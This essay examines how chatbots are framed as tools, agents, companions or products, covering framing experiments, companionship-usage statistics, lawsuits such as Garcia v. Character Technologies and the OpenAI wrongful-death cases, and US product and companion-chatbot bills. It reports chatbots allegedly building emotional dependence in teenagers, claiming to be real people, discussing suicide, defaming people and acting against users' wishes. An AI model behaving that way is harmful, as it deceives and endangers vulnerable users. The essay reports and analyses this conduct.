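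The machine video's one effect was that its viewers agreed with only 57% of the contradictory responses, perhaps because an explanation of how a model produces text made them more alert to nonsense. The tool video had no such effect. It also described the model as something other than a person, but it did not concentrate on how the model works.

Using Theta also weakened what some people had learned from the videos. Among those who watched the companion video, the average cognitive rating was 5.83 for people who rated the models before the task and 5.41 for people who rated them afterwards. In the tool group, the averages were 5.33 and 4.79. A few minutes with an unreliable chatbot affected these ratings almost as much as the companion video had in the first experiment. This suggests that advertising can't easily maintain an impression that repeatedly fails to match how the product behaves.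 By the same reasoning, a chatbot that remembers its user's birthday might strengthen the companion framing more than any video could.

Chen and colleagues measured beliefs straight after a single message, so their experiments don't show how long the effect lasts. The second experiment took place nine months later but used different people, so it shows that the video still worked on new participants but not whether the first group still believed it. Outside a laboratory, people hear conflicting messages many times, often from somebody they have reason to trust or distrust. Repetition could build up a much larger effect, or the messages could cancel each other out. Theta only answered trivia, and a wrong answer about food passing through the oesophagus does a participant no harm, so the task is a poor guide to how a lonely person would respond to advice from a chatbot they had talked to for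 a year.

### Whom people credit and blame

A framing can also affect whom people hold responsible. In the best-known case, the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that a Paris collective called Obvious had produced with AI, for $432,500 in October 2018. Christie's said that the picture was "not the product of a human mind". But Obvious had selected, printed and marketed it, and had apparently produced it with lightly altered code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist. All the money went to Obvious, and Barrat wasn't paid.

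Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, used a similar story to study how people divide responsibility. In their first experiment, everyone read the same account of an AI art project. Participants who saw the AI as more human-like than was typical gave it more responsibility, an average of 4.75 compared with 3.03. This was only a correlation, so in a second experiment the researchers varied the description. Some participants read about an artist who used AI as a tool, and others about an AI artist that acted for itself.

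People who read the agent version gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist who used the AI. When they divided $400,000 among the humans, as an award or a fine, they again gave the artist a smaller share and the technologist a larger one. This happened whether the story ended with a successful auction or a penalty for breaking copyright law. In both versions, though, participants held the artist more accountable than anyone else.

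The researchers had worried that human-like descriptions would make everyone involved seem less responsible, but this happened only to the artist, not to the technologist. In the missed-flight example, the man who wanted the refund corresponds to the artist and the chatbot's developer to the technologist. If people judged the two cases alike, calling the chatbot an agent would lead them to blame the man less and the developer more. This gives some support to the view that an agent's maker needs closer supervision, and is evidence against the idea that agent language simply reduces the blame on everyone involved.

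In a less reassuring experiment, cited by Epstein and colleagues, people found it more acceptable for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to do so, because they held the car responsible. The art experiment also has limits. Its agent version presented the AI as both independent and human-like, so we can't tell which trait shifted the blame. Its human roles were all individuals or groups of contributors, and people might treat a large company more harshly than a lone technologist. The researchers ran it before ChatGPT existed, and they studied what seems fair to ordinary people, which may differ from what a court would decide.

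A later experiment varied the AI itself rather than its description. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, 1,802 participants in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore judged a person who had produced something helpful or harmful using an ordinary language model, a model further trained on the person's own earlier writing, or no AI. Participants generally gave more credit to someone whose model had learned from their own work. But at least in this setting, using AI did not reduce blame for harmful content. The type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China, and British participants blamed people more for using either kind of model than for using none.

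### How many people use chatbots as companions?

The answer depends heavily on whether researchers survey people or count conversations. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few seem to have given up on people. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

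Company data, however, suggest that companionship accounts for a small share of chatbot use. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) analysed about 4.5 million conversations with Claude. Only 2.9% were "affective", meaning that the user sought coaching, counselling, companionship, romantic role-play or relationship advice for emotional or psychological reasons. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% concerned games or role-play, according to a summary on United Nations University's website.

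These figures can all be accurate, because surveys count people and companies count conversations or messages. Suppose 1,000 people each have 100 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 300 of them use it for companionship once and for other things, such as work, the rest of the time. Then 30% of the people have used it as a companion, but only 300 of the 100,000 conversations, or 0.3%, were of that kind. These hypothetical percentages are close to Gallup's and Anthropic's results.

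Definitions add to the gap. Before counting, Anthropic removed conversations in which people were creating content, such as stories and fictional dialogues, because it regarded these as using Claude as a tool. It also excluded role-play with fewer than four user messages. Both decisions are defensible, but the researchers had to decide what counts as using Claude as a tool before they could measure how often people use it as anything else. Someone who writes a story with Claude every night because they enjoy its company might not appear in the companionship figure.

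A broader category gives a larger number even when the data are the same. OpenAI also sorted messages by purpose and put 11% of ChatGPT use under "expressing", which covers reflection, exploration and play. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, defines the term as telling ChatGPT one's views or feelings without wanting information or action in return, so it could include grief or an opinion about a football match.

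A year after its first study, Anthropic used a different definition of personal use and found more of it. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked for conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. These made up about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations, each from a different user. More than half of them concerned health or careers, and only 12% were about relationships. The second study counted questions such as whether to accept a job, which the first may not have counted, so the rise from 2.9% to 6% is not evidence that people have become twice as attached to Claude.

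Survey results vary just as much with the wording of the questions. The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) reports a survey of 750 people in Britain. Nearly one in 20 relied on AI for emotional support, and one in 50 had chosen to spend time with an AI companion over a real person. But about one in five had at least once taken a chatbot's relationship advice over a therapist's or trusted friend's. A journalist could use these results to report either that AI companionship is rare or that it is widespread.

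| Source | Who or what the researchers counted | What qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gault, on Gallup | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults who use the internet | Significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots | 27% |
| Bennett School | People in Britain | Relying on AI for emotional support | Nearly 5% |
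| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude conversations, one per user | Asking what to do in one's own life | About 6% |
| United Nations University, on OpenAI | ChatGPT messages | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude conversations | Companionship or role-play | Under 0.5% |

Results also depend on who is sampled, and surveys often concentrate on the young. Nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). In Australia, where YouGov surveyed older people as well, 15% had shared personal thoughts or feelings with one. Anthropic's service is only for adults and is not designed for companionship, and Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play. Anthropic's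 low figures therefore partly reflect its own product decisions.

People who want a companion may use other services, whose conversations don't appear in Anthropic's or OpenAI's data. Character.AI, where users create characters and talk to them, says it handles 20,000 queries a second, which the Bennett School article puts at about a fifth of Google Search's volume. A widely repeated *Harvard Business Review* ranking put therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI, but it drew on posts in online forums such as Reddit and Quora, where people are more likely to write about falling in love with a chatbot than about asking it to shorten an email.

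Even perfect data on how people use chatbots would not show what they think a chatbot is. The United Nations University article concludes from message counts that "most users treat ChatGPT as a tool, not a friend", but people also ask their friends for recipes and help with job applications. Several people in *Large Language Lovers* began their relationships with such requests, and probably continued to make them. Anthropic noticed that long counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, although the user had come for something else. People who ask a chatbot for comfort do not necessarily see it as a friend, either. More than half of the Elon survey's "companion users" did not choose to call their chatbot one.

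The more useful figure depends on the decision. A legislator estimating how many people a law on companion chatbots would protect needs to count people, including those who seek company from a chatbot only once a month. Someone studying dependence needs to know how much of their time each person spends on such conversations, which neither a yes-or-no survey question nor a company-wide percentage measures. Anthropic acknowledged this gap in its 2025 study, which did not follow individual users over time.

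## How have courts classified chatbots that are blamed for harm?

American courts have only begun to classify chatbots. In the best-known case, a federal judge treated a companion chatbot as a product, but only for claims about its design, and left open whether its words were speech. The case settled before an appeals court could review her decision. Judges in these cases ask whether a system is a product, a service or speech, because American law treats harm from each differently. They rarely ask whether it is a tool, an agent or a companion.

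### Why the label matters

If a chatbot is a product, an injured person may be able to sue under strict product liability, which makes a company pay for harm caused by a defect even if the company was careful. The person still has to prove that there was a defect and that it caused the harm. If the chatbot is a service, the person usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the company had a duty to take care and failed to do so. If the harm came from speech, the company may have a defence under the US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

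The First Amendment defence has limits. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) mentions a 2017 Massachusetts case in which a court convicted a young woman of manslaughter because her texts and phone calls had pressed her boyfriend to take his own life. Although her words were speech, the First Amendment did not protect her from conviction.

The labels can also overlap. Suppose a children's book has poisonous dye in its cover and a story that gives a child nightmares. The parents could sue over the dye as a product defect, but they would probably lose a claim about the story. A chatbot's product and content are much harder to separate.

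*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service rather than a product, so it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. It predicts that negligence claims will depend mostly on whether the chatbot caused the harm, which courts must determine from the facts of each case.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

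In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI. He came to feel he was in love with one of its chatbots, a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

The companies asked the court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so Garcia had not yet proved anything.

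Character Technologies' broadest argument was that the chatbot's output was speech, which its users had a First Amendment right to receive. People can't normally go to court to defend somebody else's rights, but Judge Conway let the company defend its users' rights. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men. She added in a footnote that the chatbot itself has no First Amendment rights because it isn't a person.

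Users' rights would matter only if the output was speech, however. To argue that it was, the company compared talking to a Character.AI character with talking to a character in a video game or to another person on social media, both of which the First Amendment protects. Judge Conway replied that she needed to know how they were alike. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and other familiar devices, and the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" do the same.

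Judge Conway found more help in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. If a platform's owners write a program to remove posts that support a certain view, the program carries out their choice about what to say. Justice Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when the owners instead ask an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful". Judge Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second example, and said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, though she could have reconsidered with more evidence.

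The company also argued that Character.AI was a service. Florida's courts follow a legal text that gives physical objects such as a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of a "product". Judges elsewhere had refused to apply strict liability to the ideas in a video game that a mother blamed for her son's stabbing, or to the words and pictures of Dungeons & Dragons. California judges disagreed about social media. One thought Facebook was closer to a service, and another thought some features of social media platforms were comparable to physical goods.

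A Florida case about the taxi app Lyft offered a way to classify chatbots. Someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app was defective because it had distracted the driver. The trial judge treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it expressed.

Judge Conway made the same distinction. Garcia had complained about the app's content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and about its design. She alleged that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters with human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. She held that Character.AI is a product insofar as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not insofar as they arise from ideas or expressions within it.

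### Where does design end and expression begin?

This line is easy to apply to an age check, which has nothing to do with what a character says, but much harder to apply to human mannerisms. According to Garcia, the characters stuttered to seem nervous and used sounds such as "Uhm" and "Heh". Judge Conway listed these mannerisms among the design complaints, but they consist of text, just as a declaration of love does. Treating them as design would let a plaintiff describe much of what a companion chatbot says as design, while treating them as expression would let a company defend almost any behaviour on the grounds that it took the form of words. The judge did not have to settle this, because a few clear complaints about design were enough for the case to continue.

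Garcia's case needed both the product label and the companion framing, because the defect she alleged was that the product made a boy believe he had a companion. Characters appeared to be typing, and many insisted that they were real people. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted this human likeness as the alleged defect when it considered whether Google could be liable for supplying part of the product. Years earlier, Google employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to the text such models produce. Judge Conway thought this warning could support the conclusion that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, makes the fair objection that she could not yet consider evidence of what Google had done about the problem since 2021.

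Garcia would have had a case even if the judge had called the app a service, because her negligence claim also survived. Judge Conway did not accept that the company had the kind of duty a hospital has to a patient in its custody, but she thought it had released something with a foreseeable risk of harm that it could control. The label therefore determined only whether Garcia would have to prove carelessness. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, failed at this stage.

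### Critics, headlines and a settlement

Some law firms' headlines made the order sound more final than it was. Akin titled its account *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), although its summary explains that the judge had only declined to decide the matter at that stage. Morrison Foerster's headline, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, could easily lead someone who read no further to think that the court had also settled whether software is a product.

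FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and says that such claims against other media have failed for decades. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, and FIRE supported the request. It argued that AI output deserves protection "like expression created with any other tool", and that without an appeal the ruling might stand for years.

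FIRE's argument relies on the tool framing and works best when somebody uses the tool to express something, as when a woman asks a chatbot for a satirical poem about her mayor and publishes it. The argument fits Garcia less well, because Sewell wrote only his own side of the conversations and nobody at the company wrote the other. FIRE has a better argument based on readers' rights. People are generally free to read what they like, and it isn't obvious that this freedom should depend on whether the text has an author.

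Garcia's lawyers had answered both points before the order. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), they argued that the First Amendment protects speech, not a chatbot's predictive text, and that even if the text were speech, the protection would not cover harmful outputs of the kind that led to Sewell's death. After they won, the Tech Justice Law Project praised Judge Conway in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) for reaching what it saw as the core issue, whether the language model was a defective product.

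No appeals court ruled on these issues, and other judges may find the order persuasive but don't have to follow it. In January 2026 the two sides agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies settled several similar suits in principle at the same time (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

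### The cases against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Futurism reports that OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. According to Stanger and Schneier, OpenAI relied in the same filing on the First Amendment and on the fact that it offers ChatGPT "as is", without promising that it is accurate.

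The misuse defence depends on framing ChatGPT as a tool, since it treats the user as the one who acted. General Motors made a similar argument about intended use in the Larsen case, and it failed because crashes were foreseeable. If judges take the same approach to chatbots, OpenAI will need to do more than show that Adam broke its rules. The court will also consider whether the company could have foreseen that a distressed teenager would use ChatGPT as he did.

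Raine is now one of a large group of cases. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge began to coordinate several of them as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). The title is an administrative label, not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) puts the number at twelve and describes the order as a sign that complaints about AI have grown from isolated cases into large-scale product litigation. Bernard and Hendrix report that in October the Tech Justice Law Project and other lawyers filed four more cases, which they expected to join the group.

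One of the four cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a good life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the chatbot convinced his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The case is difficult to classify under Judge Conway's distinction between content and design. An idea about suffering is content, but the repetition may be a matter of design if OpenAI's training made the model keep returning to whatever absorbed a user. The San Francisco cases were still in progress on 1 December 2026.

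OpenAI faces similar claims in federal courts. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit over two deaths because the state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerned timing and did not classify ChatGPT.

In a Florida lawsuit, the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her answer that the First Amendment does not protect the company. The question of duty matters however a court classifies the chatbot, because the person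 harmed had never used it.

### What the states are suing over

On 1 June, Florida's attorney general filed *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), the first lawsuit by a state against OpenAI, which also names Sam Altman as a defendant. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes ten counts, including strict liability, negligence, public nuisance and a breach of Florida's law against deceptive trade practices. The state can bring these counts together without knowing how a judge will classify ChatGPT. If the court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, the strict liability count may fail while the others continue.

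On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints, which the same outside lawyers had helped to prepare. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming, especially to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They object to the company calling ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable", and even to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave the app.

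This approach may let the states avoid the argument over labels. A claim that OpenAI misled parents concerns what the company said about ChatGPT, not what ChatGPT wrote, so a judge could decide it without ruling on whether a language model's output is speech. Such a claim is also narrower, because a company could satisfy it by being more honest about the risks while still selling the same chatbot.

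The states describe ChatGPT in several ways. They criticise it for imitating human emotion to build dependence, which is a complaint about a companion. They also warn of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' wishes, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The complaints about poor tax advice would suit a faulty tool. The states need not choose between these descriptions because they can hold the company responsible under each.

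Nine state courts, including Florida's, are now considering many of the same claims. They apply different states' laws and could reach different answers. A Nebraska appeals court's decision would not bind an Arizona judge, so even a clear ruling might settle the matter in only one state.

### When a plaintiff wants the output to be a statement

In the cases about deaths, plaintiffs usually deny that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In a defamation case, the plaintiff must show that someone is responsible for a false statement that damaged the plaintiff's reputation, so plaintiffs want the court to treat the output as the company's own words.

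Several of these cases involve Google, whose AI Overviews are summaries shown above ordinary search results. Stanger and Schneier describe a defamation suit in Minnesota over one of these overviews, in which Google argued that the system merely summarised the web. In Munich, two publishers objected to a false claim in an AI Overview that they ran scams. Google told the court that nobody should trust such a summary without checking it. In May 2026 the court provisionally ordered Google to stop showing the overview, holding the company responsible for its summaries and refusing to treat it as a mere host of other people's content.

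The Munich decision is the clearest rejection so far of the idea that nobody is responsible for an AI summary. But it applies German law, and the order is provisional and can change after a full hearing. Google's two defences have some merit, since a summary does depend on its sources and people do know that chatbots make mistakes. But neither defence explains the false accusation if no source made it, and a company that puts a summary at the top of the page can expect people to read it first.

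In July 2026 Delaware judge Meghan Adams also allowed a case of this kind to continue, refusing to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit against Google (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleged that Google's Bard chatbot, the forerunner of Gemini, had accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. Adams acknowledged "a new frontier for defamation law" but said that ordinary precedents were enough to decide whether the case could begin.

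Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately biased the model against him, and he says he learned this from the chatbot. Judge Adams had not yet seen any evidence and had to take his allegations seriously, so she was right not to rule out that Google's AI "can review and understand its own programming". But a chatbot's account of its own design is weak evidence, because chatbots can make up details, as the model that played Lily did when it described a squirrel that nobody had told it about.

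### Do AI companies want it both ways?

Stanger and Schneier accuse AI companies of describing their systems' output as human speech to avoid regulation and as the machine's own doing to avoid blame. They call the result "agency without accountability".

In the spring of 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI argued in a complaint filed in a federal court in Colorado that every choice in building its chatbot Grok is an expressive act and that Grok's outputs are protected speech. But when Grok praised Hitler in the summer of 2025, xAI said that the posts came from a code update that was independent of the model, and the apology appeared under Grok's name. Air Canada likewise told a tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

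Companies can defend conflicting descriptions of their chatbots by replying that lawyers are supposed to plead in the alternative. A man sued over a dog bite, for example, may argue that his dog didn't bite his neighbour and that, if it did, the neighbour had provoked it. American courts allow conflicting defences because nobody yet knows which facts the evidence will support, and a lawyer who leaves a defence out may lose the chance to use it. According to Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a summary for law students, Character Technologies argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech or, alternatively, that the app was a service.

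This reply answers part of the charge well. Several of the positions that Stanger and Schneier set side by side do not conflict. A cinema provides a service, and the films it shows are speech. The publisher of a chemistry textbook can say that the book is protected speech, that it comes without a guarantee and that a reader who made a bomb had misused it. OpenAI's answer in Raine makes much the same three points. Someone could find them weak, or cruel to a grieving family, and still find them consistent.

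Plaintiffs also plead in the alternative. Garcia argued that the chatbot's output wasn't speech and that, even if it was, the First Amendment didn't protect it. Florida's complaint combines negligence with strict liability, which doesn't require carelessness.

Pleading in the alternative is a less convincing justification when the conflicting positions come from different disputes. According to Stanger and Schneier, Google spent two decades telling American courts that its search results are its own opinion. In Minnesota, however, it said that an AI Overview merely summarised the web, which makes Google a messenger rather than the speaker. Google may be able to defend both statements because search results and AI Overviews are different products. If a company took both positions in one case, a judge would eventually have to choose between them, but in separate cases both could succeed. American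 courts can stop a party from contradicting a position that has already won it a case, but this rule generally doesn't apply if the earlier case settled. Pleading in the alternative also doesn't cover what xAI told the public about Grok, since that was not a legal defence.

Stanger and Schneier show that the industry as a whole benefits from both descriptions, but not that each company contradicts itself. They chose examples from several companies, including an airline, and did not count how often companies take consistent positions. Their complaint is better understood as one about the law, because a company loses little by arguing each position where it helps so long as no higher court has decided whether a chatbot's output is speech.

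Stanger and Schneier propose that Congress make companies liable for what their automated systems produce, unless a human being adopts the output as their own. In the missed-flight example, the chatbot's maker would be liable for the email because the man had not read it. If he had read and sent it, he would be liable. The rule is simple and would cover most of the cases described here. But although Congress can decide by statute who pays for harm, it can't change what the Constitution protects that way. Stanger and Schneier say the First Amendment presumes a speaker who can be persuaded or shamed, while Judge Conway let Character Technologies rely on listeners' rights.

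## How do legislatures write a framing into law?

A legislature can settle by definition a question that judges would otherwise decide case by case. In the United States, some bills declare chatbots to be products, so that an injured person can sue the company more easily. Other laws and bills define a category of companion chatbots and limit how companies may offer them, especially to children. The product definitions cover nearly every chatbot, while the companion definitions vary enough that the same chatbot can be a companion under one and not under another.

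### New Jersey's product bill

AI companies usually call their chatbots services, platforms or tools, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). New Jersey Assembly bill A5607, introduced on 5 October 2026, would make them consumer products in law. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway accepted the product label only for complaints about the app's design. If A5607 passes, New Jersey judges will not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

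The advocacy groups Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay wrote the model for the bill. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), which introduces the model, states that "Chatbots are products, not people" and compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire. It defines a chatbot as any automated system that generates information in a way that "simulates interpersonal interactions or conversation", which covers both a bank's automated help desk and a virtual girlfriend.

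The model bill's short liability section gives each provider a duty to prevent injuries from the use of its chatbot. The provider must pay for any injury it causes a user through the chatbot, even if it took all reasonable care and the user got the chatbot from someone else. Chatbots also count as products in product liability cases. New Jersey's version keeps the duty and the liability even when there was no carelessness, and it applies to a chatbot's developer and to businesses that make the chatbot available.

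These rules may impose broader liability than the word "product" suggests. Ordinary strict liability requires a defect, so the maker of a sound kitchen knife isn't liable when a cook cuts a finger. The model law's liability section doesn't mention a defect. If a user tore a muscle while following a chatbot's sensible advice about marathon training, the wording could therefore allow a claim. A court might still find that the chatbot didn't cause the injury, or might read a defect requirement into the section because it refers to product liability.

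The new duty is also limited to protecting users. The widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting could not rely on a duty like this, because the gunman, not her husband, was the user. She would have to bring an ordinary product claim instead.

On 19 October an Assembly committee approved A5607 by a vote of 5–1–1 and sent it to the appropriations committee, where it remained in mid-November. Both chambers and the governor must still approve it. Other legislatures are considering similar wording. An Illinois bill, the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act*, defines a chatbot in almost the same way and states that chatbots "are deemed products for the purpose of strict liability". Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* reports that legislators in seven states had introduced the model bill in 2026 by the time Representative Foushee introduced a federal version,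 H.R. 9619.

Ross Barnes, an AI consultant whom Giella interviewed, expects one state's law to spread in practice because companies will build to the strictest standard rather than maintain fifty versions of a product. This is plausible for safety features, since a company that adds one for New Jersey may as well keep it everywhere. It is less plausible for liability, because a company can offer the same chatbot in every state and still owe compensation regardless of fault only where a statute requires it.

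### The federal AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, which would make every AI system a "covered product". Hawley pointed out that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures a child, and asked, "Why should AI be treated any differently", according to MLex's *US Senators Hawley, Durbin introduce bill to classify AI systems as products* (2025).

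The bill defines an AI system as "any software, data system, application, tool, or utility" that can produce or help produce predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions. A system that people call a tool and that acts like an agent could therefore still be a product in law. The bill's first finding describes AI systems as products that "shift decision-making power and responsibility away from humans". Brookings objects to language of this kind because it can hide the people who are responsible, but Durbin and Hawley use it in a bill that makes developers liable.

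Unlike the New Jersey model, the AI LEAD Act still requires a defect for strict liability. An injured person could also sue over careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. To win on careless design, they would usually have to show that the developer could have chosen a reasonable alternative that reduced the risk. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a version that ends a conversation about methods of suicide and refers the user to a crisis line.

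Several provisions would counter arguments that companies have already made in court. In Raine, OpenAI blamed the user's misuse of ChatGPT, but the bill covers products that are dangerous when misused in foreseeable ways. OpenAI also said it offers ChatGPT "as is", but the bill would make terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability. The bill's definition of "design" includes the choice of training data and "unexpected skills or behaviors". That definition would help someone like Mathias Habib's father argue that ChatGPT's repetition of the same ideas was part of its design, even if nobody at OpenAI planned it.

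In the missed-flight example, both the man and the airline could sue under the bill, because it covers financial harm to any person or company. If the airline had paid the refund, it could try to prove that the chatbot's readiness to lie was a defect. The man would count as a "deployer" because he used the system, but he would normally be liable only if he had substantially modified the chatbot or deliberately misused it.

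The main question neither product bill can settle is whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The AI LEAD Act declares that it sets rules for product liability "without implicating expressive speech", but a court applying the First Amendment does not have to agree. The bill would also apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* raises concerns that this would be unfair to companies that could not have known the rules. Durbin's answer to companies was to "keep innovating, but do it responsibly", as quoted in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office.

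Congress has only until January to pass the bill before it lapses. Durbin retires that month, as Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, so somebody else would have to introduce it again.

### What makes a chatbot a companion?

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, applies to chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, whatever purpose their makers sell them for.

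A rival Californian bill from the same year, AB 1064, instead listed the things a companion does. WaTech (2025), Washington State's technology agency, quotes its definition in a presentation. A companion chatbot "simulates a sustained humanlike relationship" by doing all of the following:

- keeping information from earlier conversations to personalise later ones;
- asking emotional questions that go beyond a reply to what the user wrote;
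- sustaining a continuing conversation about the user's personal life.

New York's companion law also refers to memory and unprompted conversation. The New Jersey Legislature's *NJ A4732*, a separate bill on companions, begins its definition much as AB 1064 does. If New Jersey passed both its bills, it could therefore treat the same chatbot as a product when deciding who pays for an injury and as a companion when deciding what to tell the user.

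The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), or GUARD Act, has defined AI companions in two ways. When Hawley introduced the bill in October 2025, the definition covered chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, therapy or emotional interaction. In 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced it with a definition under which a companion must simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" and also meet one of two conditions. One is that it persistently suggests affection for the user, or engages with the user's "emotional disclosures". The other is that it has a lasting persona and presents itself as a "sentient being, fictional character, or social entity".

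Three imaginary systems show how much a law's wording matters. A general assistant answers questions on any subject and remembers its user. An airline's refund bot handles only refunds. A romantic chatbot plays a devoted partner, remembers every conversation and starts conversations itself.

| Law or bill | General assistant | Refund bot | Romantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model for New Jersey's A5607 (product) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
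| AI LEAD Act (product) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| California's SB 243 (companion) | Probably covered | Probably not | Covered |
| AB 1064's definition (companion) | Only if it asks emotional questions unprompted and keeps up a personal conversation | Not covered | Covered |
| GUARD Act, as amended (companion) | Disputed | Not covered if it can discuss only refunds | Covered |

The definitions give the same result for the romantic chatbot but not for the general assistant. The interviews in *Large Language Lovers* suggest that general-purpose chatbots can meet social needs, which would bring the assistant within California's definition. Its developer could keep it outside AB 1064's definition by making sure it never asked how the user was feeling unless the user raised the subject first. An inspector could check for such unprompted questions by reading the code and prompts, but a company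 could also remove only those questions and keep everything else that made people attached.

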